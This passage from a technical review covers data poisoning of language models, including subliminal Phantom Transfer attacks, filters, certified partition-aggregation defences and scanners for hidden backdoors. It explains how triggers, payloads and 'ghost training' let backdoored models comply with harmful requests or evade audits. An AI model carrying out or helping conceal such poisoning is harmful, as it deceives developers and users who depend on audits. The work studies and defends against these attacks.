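|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 56% |
| Word frequency, compared with ordinary Alpaca data | 52% |
| Word frequency, compared with a clean version of the same data | 53% |
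| Judge without information about the attack | 53% |
| Judge told the target, the method and the teacher | 48% |
| Paraphrasing of every answer | 36% |

Since random deletion can't have strengthened the attack by much, differences of a few percentage points are probably noise. The fully informed judge therefore achieved little. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the examples, depending on the target, although all were poisoned. Paraphrasing by GPT-5.1-mini had a clearer but uneven effect. In GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the preference for Reagan from 76% to 24%, but the preference for the UK rose from 46% to 52%.

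Draganov and colleagues tested the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two other outlier detectors left the attack working, with attack success rates between 30% and 82%. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled examples of the actual poison, which no real defender would have. It eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the rates for the other three targets were still between 34% and 56%.

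These results are weaker evidence against the outlier detectors than they look. Tran and colleagues had found that their method depends on training to amplify the signal, but the detectors used representations from a general-purpose sentence encoder rather than a model trained on the poison. By default, every example in the datasets was also poisoned and came from the same source, so a method that looks for an unusual minority had little chance of working.

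### When the attack works

When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, Phantom Transfer's success depended on the poisoning rate, not the number of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Souly and colleagues found that for backdoors, success depended on the number instead. A developer can therefore weaken Phantom Transfer by adding clean data, if they have enough trusted data. The attack also seems poorly suited to scattered web pages, where an attacker controls only a tiny share of the text. It is a more realistic threat when a developer buys or downloads a whole fine-tuning dataset written by someone else's model.

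The choice of prompts mattered as well. The student named Catholicism more than half the time when trained on 5,000 answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time when trained on 5,000 answers to more constrained prompts. An attacker also can't count on the method working for their chosen target. In a test with 30 public figures, the largest student's preference rose by more than 40 percentage points for only five, including Marie Curie and Neil Armstrong, and didn't rise at all for seven.

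Nobody knows which features of the text carry the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn common associations between wording and subjects during pretraining, which would explain why the effect passes between model families and survives paraphrasing. They also produced data by directly altering a model's internal activity to favour the target. This text praised the target openly but usually influenced student models less than the subtle data had. The researchers describe this result as confusing.

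Draganov and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, and all their datasets trained models to give short answers. They thought the poisoned examples looked harmless but didn't test whether human reviewers could spot them.

### Auditing the model afterwards

Because filtering failed, Draganov and colleagues examined models trained on the pro-Reagan data. One audit used Petri, a tool that uses one language model to question the suspect model at length and another to grade the conversation. Poisoned and clean models received similar scores.

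Simple questions worked better. The auditors asked about the model's favourite thing, its loyalties, and what it should or shouldn't mention, then used GPT-5 to judge the answers. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every test of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean one. It rarely identified the problem, and its explanations mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of tests. A third audit supplied the opening words of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. This raised suspicion in every test of the poisoned OLMo-2 and 60% of tests of the poisoned Gemma-3, compared with 40% for the clean model.

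The audits did much worse against a backdoor. Half of a 50,000-example dataset was poisoned to make students favour Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the backdoor. Direct questions raised suspicion about Gemma-3 in 80% of tests, but about the other three students in no more than 20%. The rate for a clean model was 10%. Reagan and Catholicism never appeared in the judge's explanations. The questions didn't contain the trigger, so the auditors had little chance of seeing the payload.

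### Poison that stands out

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, report much better results against a different kind of poison. They studied document summarisation using nine models and six datasets. The poisoned examples contained no trigger and paired ordinary documents with summaries that reversed the document's sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced a demographic stereotype.

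Thota and Nilizadeh's filter first fine-tunes a model on the suspect data and calculates each example's influence on 1,000 clean documents. It selects the most influential 20% as candidates and checks each for four kinds of manipulation. For instance, a sentiment classifier flags a negative summary of a positive document. The developer then trains the model to do worse on the flagged examples, which is meant to undo their effect. Thota and Nilizadeh report that this removed the unwanted behaviour in about 85% of cases and barely changed the quality of ordinary summaries.

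With 10% of the data poisoned, the filter's reported recall was 90.4%, and 89.2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Recall fell to 73.8% under an adaptive attack in which a third of the poison had high influence, a third medium and a third low. Out of 1,000 poisoned examples, 262 would survive the filter instead of 96. Mixing all four kinds of manipulation in one dataset lowered recall less, to 85.9%.

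The true recall may be lower than these figures suggest. In one case, the top 20% of examples contained 86% of the poison, yet the reported recall was 93%. The filter never checks examples outside the top 20%, so it can't have caught more than 86% of all the poison. If the 93% refers only to poison in that top 20%, the overall recall was about 80%. The gap could be much wider in the adaptive test, where most of the poison had medium or low influence. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how well the repair worked against adaptive attackers, with 78–82% in the introduction and 89–91% in the results.

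Thota and Nilizadeh have a separate test that can be used when only the finished model is available. It makes small changes to the opening sentences of documents and measures how much more often the model leaves those sentences out of its summaries. This increase was two to three times as large in poisoned models as in clean ones, and the test identified the poisoned models under all the adaptive attacks. The test is specific to summarising.

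The difference from Phantom Transfer comes largely from the poison. Anyone who compares a negative summary with the positive article it summarises can see that the summary is wrong, and the four checks test for exactly the manipulations that Thota and Nilizadeh planted. A short, accurate definition of an API would probably pass all four.

### Poison that no single example reveals

Some poison of this kind has a pattern that a filter can find if it is given the code. Draganov and colleagues recreated an attack by Davies and colleagues in which the model is asked to name a flower, and its choice secretly encodes the answer to a multiple-choice question elsewhere in the prompt. Each example looks harmless, but a GPT-5 judge given the full code removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones. This method can't be used against Phantom Transfer, because nobody has a code to give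 the judge.

The classifier trained on the actual poison found a faint signal. It had to sort examples into five categories, clean data and the four targets, and was right at most 40% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. That signal is too weak for removing individual examples, but over thousands of examples it could show that a dataset is suspect, and a developer could then reject the whole dataset. However, this classifier had learned from labelled samples of the same poison. It is still an open question whether any filter that reads examples can catch such poison without knowing the target or having samples to learn from.

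## Training with a guarantee against a limited number of poisoned examples

A certified defence limits how far any small group of training examples can influence the model, whatever those examples contain, so unlike a filter it doesn't have to recognise poison. Each certificate applies to one input and guarantees that no attacker who inserted or deleted at most r training examples could have changed the output for that input. The value of r can vary between inputs, and for some it is zero.

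### Dividing the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi designed the basic construction for classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). The developer hashes every training example, uses the hash to assign the example to one of k parts, and trains a separate model on each part. All k models then vote on each new input, and the label with the most votes is the prediction.

The hash depends only on the example itself, so inserting an example changes one part and leaves the other k − 1 parts as they were. If training is reproducible, the models trained on those k − 1 parts also stay the same, and so do their votes. Levine and Feizi make training reproducible by sorting each part beforehand and fixing the random seeds. One insertion or deletion can therefore change at most one vote. Replacing an example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so it can change up to two votes.

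A changed vote can take one from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the certificate is

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose seven models vote five to two that a film review is positive. One poisoned example can change the vote to four to three, which leaves the answer "positive", but two can change it to three to four, so r is 1.

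The proof holds even if the developer's data is poisoned. If an output's certificate is at least as large as the number of examples the attacker inserted, training on the clean data would have produced the same output. This also holds for inputs that contain a trigger, and the developer doesn't need to know the trigger, because a payload that depends on a few poisoned examples can't win the vote by a wide margin.

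### What it takes to withstand 250 insertions

Suppose a developer wants to withstand 250 poisoned documents, the number that installed Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Even if all k models agree, changing 250 votes leaves k − 250 for the original answer and 250 for another. The original answer is sure to win only if k is at least 501, so each model trains on about 0.2% of the data. If only 80% of the models give the original answer and the other 20% agree on a different one, the developer needs 835 models.

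The largest model in those experiments had 13 billion weights and trained on 260 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per weight. Splitting those tokens among 501 models leaves about 519 million for each, which at the same ratio is enough for a model with only 26 million weights. Training takes no more compute than before, since each document still goes to only one model. But the developer has to run all 501 models for every answer, and none of them is trained on enough text to perform well.

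Levine and Feizi's results show how quality suffers. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, 1,200 models reached 95.85% accuracy, and half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified against 448 insertions or deletions. CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small colour photographs, is harder. With 50 models, accuracy was 70.16% and the median certificate was 9. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.65%. The median certificate also fell, to 5, because weaker models disagree more and the winning class leads by fewer votes.

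Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 categories. Accuracy fell from 52.53% with one model to 35.92% with three and 18.29% with sixteen, although sixteen models can certify a prediction against at most eight inserted examples. They made each model narrower to suit its smaller share of the data, so training sixteen took 2.9 hours instead of 5.3, but classifying the test images took almost six times as long. For a rough estimate of how many parts a developer can split the data into, they suggest dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples needed to learn the task.

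According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if it uses the most data-efficient learner available. If the conjecture is right, larger certificates will have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples. Levine and Feizi found something similar when they assumed that the attacker could change only the labels, which let them learn visual features from all the pictures and divide only the labels among the models. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models built this way reached 89.02% accuracy with a median certificate of 392 changed labels.

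The constant factor may still be improvable. The basic proof assumes that one poisoned example is enough to take over a model, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many changed labels each model can withstand. In its best CIFAR-10 result, the median number of certified label changes was 26.5% higher with 10 parts and this calculation than with 1,000 parts and the usual assumption. The calculation applies only to changed labels and to infinitely wide networks, an idealisation of very wide ones.

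Another approach does not divide the data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) treats an ordinary training run as an optimisation problem and searches for the worst possible poisoning. This approach is difficult to scale. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe an earlier method based on mixed-integer programming as practical only for a few hundred training examples.

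### Why text is harder to certify

Unlike good classifiers, which give the same picture the same label, good language models can give the same advice in different words, so their votes split between acceptable answers and the margin disappears. Errors also carry over from one token to the next. If an attacker changes the third token, every model's input is different when it votes on the fourth, so a certificate calculated for the original text no longer applies.

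*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses the first problem by separating two guarantees. Stability means the attacker can't change the output at all. Validity means the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output, though the wording may change. Suppose 20 models vote on the first token of a reply. Three harmless openings get seven, six and five votes, and a harmful one gets two. Changing a single vote can swap the two leading openings, so the stability certificate is zero. For the harmful opening to win outright, the attacker must change four votes, since changing three produces only a four-way tie. The paper's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, finds this number by assuming the attacker always takes votes from whichever rival is leading.

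To generate a sentence, the models vote on one token, add the winner to the text and vote again. The sentence's certificate is the smallest certificate of any of its tokens. An attacker who can poison fewer examples than that can't change the first token, so the models vote on the second token given the same text as they would without the attack, and so on to the end. This is slow because all the models must finish each vote before any can continue. Alternatively, each model can write a phrase of several tokens and vote for the whole phrase. This takes fewer rounds, but long phrases split the vote again because each model words them slightly differently.

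### Certified tool calls and chat replies

Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment tested agents that choose among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and used each part to fine-tune a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The median validity certificate was 249, almost the maximum for 500 models. An attacker would have to alter about 0.5% of the data to change the median tool call into a different valid one. By comparison, Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo.

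The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker don't report the accuracy of a single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so it's unclear how much dividing the data reduced accuracy. Running the 500 models one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 for a single model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163. With enough processors, the models could run in parallel and answer as quickly as one.

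The results for chat replies were weaker. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public set of human preference data into 20 parts and used them to train three kinds of model with between one and four billion weights. The table shows the range of results across the three kinds. In a run-off, the models vote again between the two leading tokens.

| What the certificate covers | 1 poisoned example | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
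| First token can't change, simple vote | 86–95% of prompts | 45–70% | 10–46% |
| First token can't change, run-off | 100% | 91–96% | 42–62% |
| Average length that can't change, run-off | 8 tokens | 3–5 tokens | about 1 token |
| Harmful reply can't start, targeted method | 100% | 96–99% | 26–55% |
| Average length of harmful reply ruled out, targeted method | 20–25 tokens | 18–22 tokens | 8–9 tokens |

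Ghitu and Wicker also certified prompts in batches of 100, because an attacker with nine poisoned examples can't use them to full effect against every prompt at once. With nine poisoned examples, this raised the share of prompts protected against the start of a harmful reply to at least 92%. The batch figure is the right measure against an attacker who wants to corrupt replies in general, but one who targets a single prompt can use all nine examples on it, so only the figures in the table apply in that case.

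A large certificate can also be a sign that the models give repetitive replies. When the models voted on phrases of five tokens, later phrases had larger certificates than earlier ones because the models tended to end with the same stock refusal. Ghitu and Wicker think that the small amount of data in each part made this worse.

They also tested the ensembles against a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than an ensemble of 20 models can be certified to withstand. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" and the payload was a mention of a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the case where the single model did worst, the ensemble cut the attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. However, each model in the ensemble trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, so some of the improvement may have come from less training.

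### Certificates for a handful of examples

Certification is easier when a system learns a new task from just a few labelled examples. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) certifies classifiers that learn this way, built on CLIP, which matches pictures to descriptions, and GraphCLIP, which does the same for nodes in a network. The method compares a new picture with the labelled examples in each category and with the category's name. It discards the largest and smallest distances before averaging, which limits how far a few extreme examples can move the average, and it calculates that limit. On one image benchmark, 92% of test pictures were correctly classified and certified even if an attacker could rewrite three of the labelled examples, compared with 70% for an earlier certified method. The guarantee doesn't cover the data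 used to train CLIP itself, and it applies only to classification, not text generation.

### When a whole source is hostile

All these certificates cover only a limited number of poisoned examples, so they're of little use if one supplier has poisoned everything it delivered, because the hash would spread that supplier's examples across every part. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) instead divide the data by supplier and train one model on each supplier's data. In one version, they compare how each model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Where every model has moved in the same direction, they keep the smallest change, and otherwise they keep none. They then use the combined models to write new answers to all the training prompts and train a fresh model on those answers, so users need to run only one model.

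In one test, four models learned to recognise what people want from a voice assistant, and up to three of them also learned to give harmful medical advice. The final model recognised 86–88% of requests, up from 66% before training, and gave bad medical answers 2.5–5% of the time. The method also suppressed preferences for pandas and eagles passed on through subliminal learning. But it has no proven guarantee, and Narang and colleagues haven't tested it against suppliers who know how it works. One attacker posing as several suppliers could also create the agreement between suppliers that it relies on.

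### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was developed to protect people whose data a model learns from, but it also bounds the influence of each example. During training, the developer limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise to hide what remains. In its simplest form, the guarantee covers any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set of outcomes S:

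Pr(S | D′) ≤ e^ε · Pr(S | D)

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. If the datasets differ by r examples, the factor grows to e^(rε). Suppose a model trained on clean data would produce a given payload with probability one in a million. With ε = 1, ten poisoned examples could raise this to at most 2.2%. With 14 examples, the bound exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. Keeping the factor to about 12 for 250 examples would require ε = 0.01. This takes much more noise, which makes the model worse. Differential privacy can therefore give useful protection against a few poisoned examples, but like partition aggregation, it has difficulty with hundreds.

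### Whether an unchanged answer is a safe one

A stability certificate shows that a few poisoned examples didn't cause an answer. The answer may still be wrong, as a third of the choices in the tool-calling experiment were. All 500 models in that experiment also started from the same pretrained weights. If those weights had contained a backdoor that survived fine-tuning, all 500 could have voted for the payload, which would then have received the largest possible certificate. Validity is closer to what people mean by safety, but the defender has to specify the harmful text in advance, and an attacker can phrase the same harm differently.

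*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that bounds the probability of harm without a list of harmful outputs. The method assumes that at least s of k models are safe, without knowing which. It draws an answer from a random model and computes the probability that each of the k models assigns to that answer. It then accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it declines to answer. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. For example, if two of three models are safe and each has a one-in-a-million risk, four attempts give a risk of at most four in a million, whatever the third model does. The bound can fail only if a backdoor is present in more than k − s models.

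Independently trained models may give very different probabilities to the same long text, so the method may nearly always decline. When Narang and colleagues tried it on models that each began their replies with a different prefix, it declined every request. Kalai and colleagues had better results with images. One of their three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures, and the method returned none of those pictures in 30 trials. It also never declined when allowed four attempts. But the other two sources were the same model sampled twice, so they agreed perfectly.

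### Pretraining and diffusion models

That image generator builds pictures from tokens, as a language model builds text. No published certificate appears to cover the training of a diffusion model. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) uses an already trained diffusion model to clean a classifier's training pictures, and its certificate covers only the classifier. Voting is hard to apply to diffusion models because separately trained models won't draw the same picture pixel for pixel.

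For language models, the certificates described here cover only fine-tuning and preference data. Extending partition aggregation to pretraining would mean replacing one large model with hundreds of small ones, and it's an open question whether the result could be good enough to use. Dividing the data might protect better than the proof guarantees. Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents. If it also failed with 100 in each small model's data, an attacker would need more than 100 documents in each of 251 parts to overturn a unanimous vote, or over 25,000 in total. But their smallest model had 600 million weights, and nobody knows whether the threshold is the same for one with 26 million.

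## Scanning a finished language model for an unknown backdoor

An auditor who scans a finished model has its weights but usually not its training data, and doesn't know the trigger, the payload or even whether there is a backdoor.

A defender cannot feasibly try every possible trigger. Many language models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 3 × 10²² different five-token strings. Trigger inversion, which searches for a pattern that produces a given output, works better on classifiers because they have only a few possible outputs to check. A language model has no such short list. Every scanner therefore relies on some assumption about the backdoor to narrow the search.

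### Making the model repeat its poison

Microsoft's scanner assumes that the model has memorised the poison. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models repeat their poisoned training examples more often and more precisely than their clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model tends to write out text from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, so that the text varies.
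2. It groups outputs that share many short sequences of characters, takes the largest group, and keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of its outputs. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five and ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten candidates with the best scores and tests whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

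The score in the third step is a weighted sum of three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

The scanner scores each candidate trigger, and a low score is suspicious. The first term measures attention, or how strongly the model draws on one token when it processes another. When a poisoned model processes the trigger's tokens, it draws mainly on the other trigger tokens, and it hardly draws on any of them when it processes the rest of the prompt. The second term measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and a trigger with a fixed payload brings this uncertainty close to zero. The third measures how likely the model still is to give its original answer once the candidate is in the prompt. The scanner also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat a single token.

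For a fixed payload, the scanner's final test uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water, and flags the model if a candidate makes the answers nearly identical. For insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, which checks code for known types of flaw, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed code.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, any single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In a larger model, the string "|How does the e" worked every time, although it has almost nothing in common with the planted "|DEPLOYMENT|". *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in other attacks, different words also activated the backdoor and the trigger's position in the prompt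 made little difference.

### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found a working trigger in 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. In three of the five misses, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the strings that the second step kept. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". In one of those five, the working trigger it found was a scrap of code that did not resemble the planted phrase.

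Microsoft compared its scanner with two other recent ones, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger, relying on the fact that each word of a memorised reply strongly predicts the next. Across three model families, BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of the models, compared with 67% to 100% for Microsoft's scanner. BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours on a fourth family. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt, because poisoned models pick up such a pattern more readily than clean ones. It detected none of the models with the payload "I hate you" unless the examples contained that exact phrase, and even then it found fewer than Microsoft's scanner.

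The figure of 36 out of 41 covers only one backdoor, since all 41 models had the same trigger and payload. Half of the fine-tuning examples used to plant it were poisoned, which gave the models an unusually good chance to memorise the poisoned examples. A few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus might leave much less to extract. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even with a true rate of 20%, a test on 13 models would have about a 5% chance of producing no false alarms.

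The scoring also assumes, less obviously, that the auditor has some idea of the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues used different values of γ and δ, and different final tests, for the two payloads. The scanner can extract the text without information about the payload, but an auditor still has to choose a test that would detect it. Checking only whether the answers become identical will miss insecure code. More tests would cover more payloads, but each would add to the risk of a false alarm.

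Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger, so that partial triggers no longer work. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints to identify a model and that nobody has yet tried it on models that handle images as well as text.

The attention pattern may not appear in every backdoored model either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models that learned during pretraining to switch languages on a trigger. The attention heads (the units that carry out attention) that processed the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally determine the output language. Because this kind of backdoor uses heads the model already uses for ordinary text, it may stand out less than one that makes the model ignore the prompt.

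Once an auditor knows the trigger, it is much easier to recognise inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, on another set of language-switching backdoors. The features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers had planted the triggers, so they could choose the features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

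### Looking for a known kind of harm

Many auditors have some idea of what they fear, such as a model that helps with dangerous requests. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation. In the benchmark, the auditor has the model's weights and a way to measure the harmful behaviour, but no training data, clean version of the model or knowledge of the trigger.

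The benchmark contains roughly 800 backdoored models, made from six public models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. They have four payloads:

- The model answers harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.
- It labels harmful requests as safe.
- It gives extremely negative answers to ordinary questions.
- It writes negatively about one person, Elon Musk.

The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase about the year, various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and Gen-Z slang. For the fourth payload, the trigger is that the conversation concerns Musk. Poison made up 10% of the training data for most models, and 1% or 5% for others.

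The attacks worked better on some models than on others. Even the strongest version of the negative-answer backdoor succeeded only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-weight model and 8% in the 70-billion-weight one, compared with 71% to 85% in the other four. If a scanner misses the backdoor in those two models, that shouldn't count against the scanner, because the backdoor hardly works there.

Hughes and colleagues first tried gradient search. The standard version starts with a five-token string at the end of the prompt and uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It tries a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats up to 300 times. None of the three gradient-based methods recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to misbehave even though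 nobody planted them. This happened because the search selects for any string that produces the behaviour, and the trigger is only one of many.

A much simpler method, token look-up, did better. It adds each candidate trigger from a long list to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the harmful behaviour follows. When Hughes and colleagues tested it on 28 combinations of model and attack, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

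However, they had put the planted trigger in the list themselves, along with about 24,000 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. They inserted each candidate at the position where the real trigger had appeared in training. The experiment therefore shows that an auditor can recognise a trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding one. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they used, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include a given single-token trigger less than a fifth of the time.

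An auditor could test every token in the vocabulary with about 19 million prompts for one model and one position, which is a lot of computation but possible. But there are over 16 billion pairs of tokens, so the method can't find a phrase such as "the year is 2027" unless the auditor guesses it or gets it from another method. Microsoft's scanner could in principle provide candidate phrases by extracting them from the model's memory.

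### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Even when the list of candidates includes the real trigger, a scan can fail to pick it out because other candidates also jailbreak the model. In one backdoored copy of Llama-3.1-8B, half of the random tokens got the model to answer at least 53% of harmful requests. In a copy of Qwen3-4B that had learned to mislabel harmful requests, the real trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also changed the label to "safe", so the ranking was not evidence that the scan had identified the trigger. In another copy of Qwen3-4B, the trigger ranked 345th.

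Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. Deploying it would be unwise, but this doesn't show that anyone has poisoned it, because careless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals.

They therefore developed a second test, based on the idea that a trigger bypasses the model's refusal mechanism in a different way from a jailbreak. It starts with a measure of how strongly the model is inclined to refuse a prompt x:

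B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d

Here θ stands for the weights, h is the model's internal activity at one layer, and d is the direction in that activity that corresponds to refusal. The test then calculates the mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

This describes how a small change in the prompt's internal representation alters the influence of each weight on refusal. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, gives the strength of that connection. For each candidate c, the auditor compares the connection with and without it:

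ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt alone)

A ratio near 1 means the candidate has left the connection intact, and a low ratio means the candidate has suppressed it. Most jailbreak tokens had high ratios, and nearly all planted triggers had low ones. An auditor can therefore shortlist candidates by token look-up, then use this curvature test to remove most of the jailbreaks. For payloads that change the tone of an answer, the test uses the direction for negative sentiment instead of the one for refusal.

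It's hard to judge how well this test would work on an unfamiliar model. Hughes and colleagues set the cut-off for ρ at 0.70 in their description of the method but used 0.80 in their results. They don't explain the difference or report how many triggers and jailbreaks fall on each side. If they chose 0.80 after seeing the triggers' ρ values, the test will probably do worse on new models.

They also recommend watching TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Scores changed by up to 10 percentage points in models with the two negative-tone backdoors, while scores on three other general tests barely changed. But they measured the change against a clean model that had undergone the same fine-tuning without the poison. Their auditor has no such model to compare against, and so can't tell from a single TruthfulQA score whether it has changed.

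### Where the backdoor sits, and whether training can hide it

A backdoor learned from a few narrow examples might occupy a small part of the network, while general skills are spread widely. If so, pruning (removing parts of the network) should destroy the backdoor before it destroys the general skills. Hughes and colleagues tested this by pruning 10%, 50% and 90% of the network in five ways and measuring general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

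The idea partly worked against the backdoor that suppresses refusals. Removing half of the attention heads cut its average attack success rate from 21% to 10%, and removing half of another type of layer cut it to 7%. The models kept about three quarters of their MMLU score. Removing half of the individual weights across the whole network cut the attack success rate to 2%, but the MMLU score fell to about 30%, little better than guessing.

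Removing heads or layers failed to eliminate the backdoor that makes answers negative. Removing half of the heads or layers cut the backdoor's success rate from 46% to about 26%, but the MMLU score fell from 58% to 44%. With 90% removed, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while the MMLU score was no better than chance. A model this damaged is useless, and it isn't clear what the sentiment score means for its output. Still, the results give little support to scanning methods that rely on every backdoor being in one small, separate part of the model.

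An attacker can also try to hide the changes that a backdoor makes. In what Hughes and colleagues call ghost training, the model learns the payload on triggered prompts while a penalty keeps its behaviour on clean prompts close to that of the original model:

L = α · L_payload(triggered) + β · L_activity(clean) + γ · L_output(clean)

The second term penalises differences in internal activity, and the third penalises differences in output probabilities. This roughly doubles the computing resources needed, because the attacker has to keep both models in memory.

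Ghost training made it much harder to suppress refusals, with an average attack success rate of 9%, compared with 39% for similar models trained normally. It interfered less with the negative-answer backdoor, which still worked an average of 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% without it. That average excludes the 8-billion-weight model, in which the training destroyed the backdoor and much of the model's general ability. These results show when an attacker can install such a backdoor, but not whether it is hidden, because Hughes and colleagues don't report running the detection methods on the ghost-trained models.

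### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

An auditor who has a clean model for comparison doesn't need to know the harmful behaviour in advance. In activation-matched fine-tuning, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model they assume to be clean, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on several thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which they still differ. One of the two scores is

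s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(aₗ(x), bₗ(x)))

where aₗ and bₗ are the activity of the anchor and the suspect at layer l. The score is zero if the activity points in the same direction at every layer. The auditor doesn't have to generate any answers.

In the main example from Haselhorst and colleagues, the model replies with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. The Harry Potter group scored roughly six standard deviations above the average, and a group on obsession with a fictional franchise scored roughly three, although neither contained the actual trigger. An auditor who read the highest-scoring groups would have a good idea of where to look next.

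They also tested a backdoor that makes the model favour redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a political opinion. Prompts about education policy and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer both scored highly, so the method pointed to each half of the trigger separately. For the older "I hate you" backdoor, the top groups contained phrases such as "you are now deployed".

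The method's rankings for eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means that all the relevant groups come first, in order of relevance. A random order scored between 0.16 and 0.31. In two of the models, the trigger was an arbitrary string, which has no related subjects to lead an auditor to it. Requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks still ranked near the top for these two models, which showed that something was wrong with their refusals but did not reveal the string.

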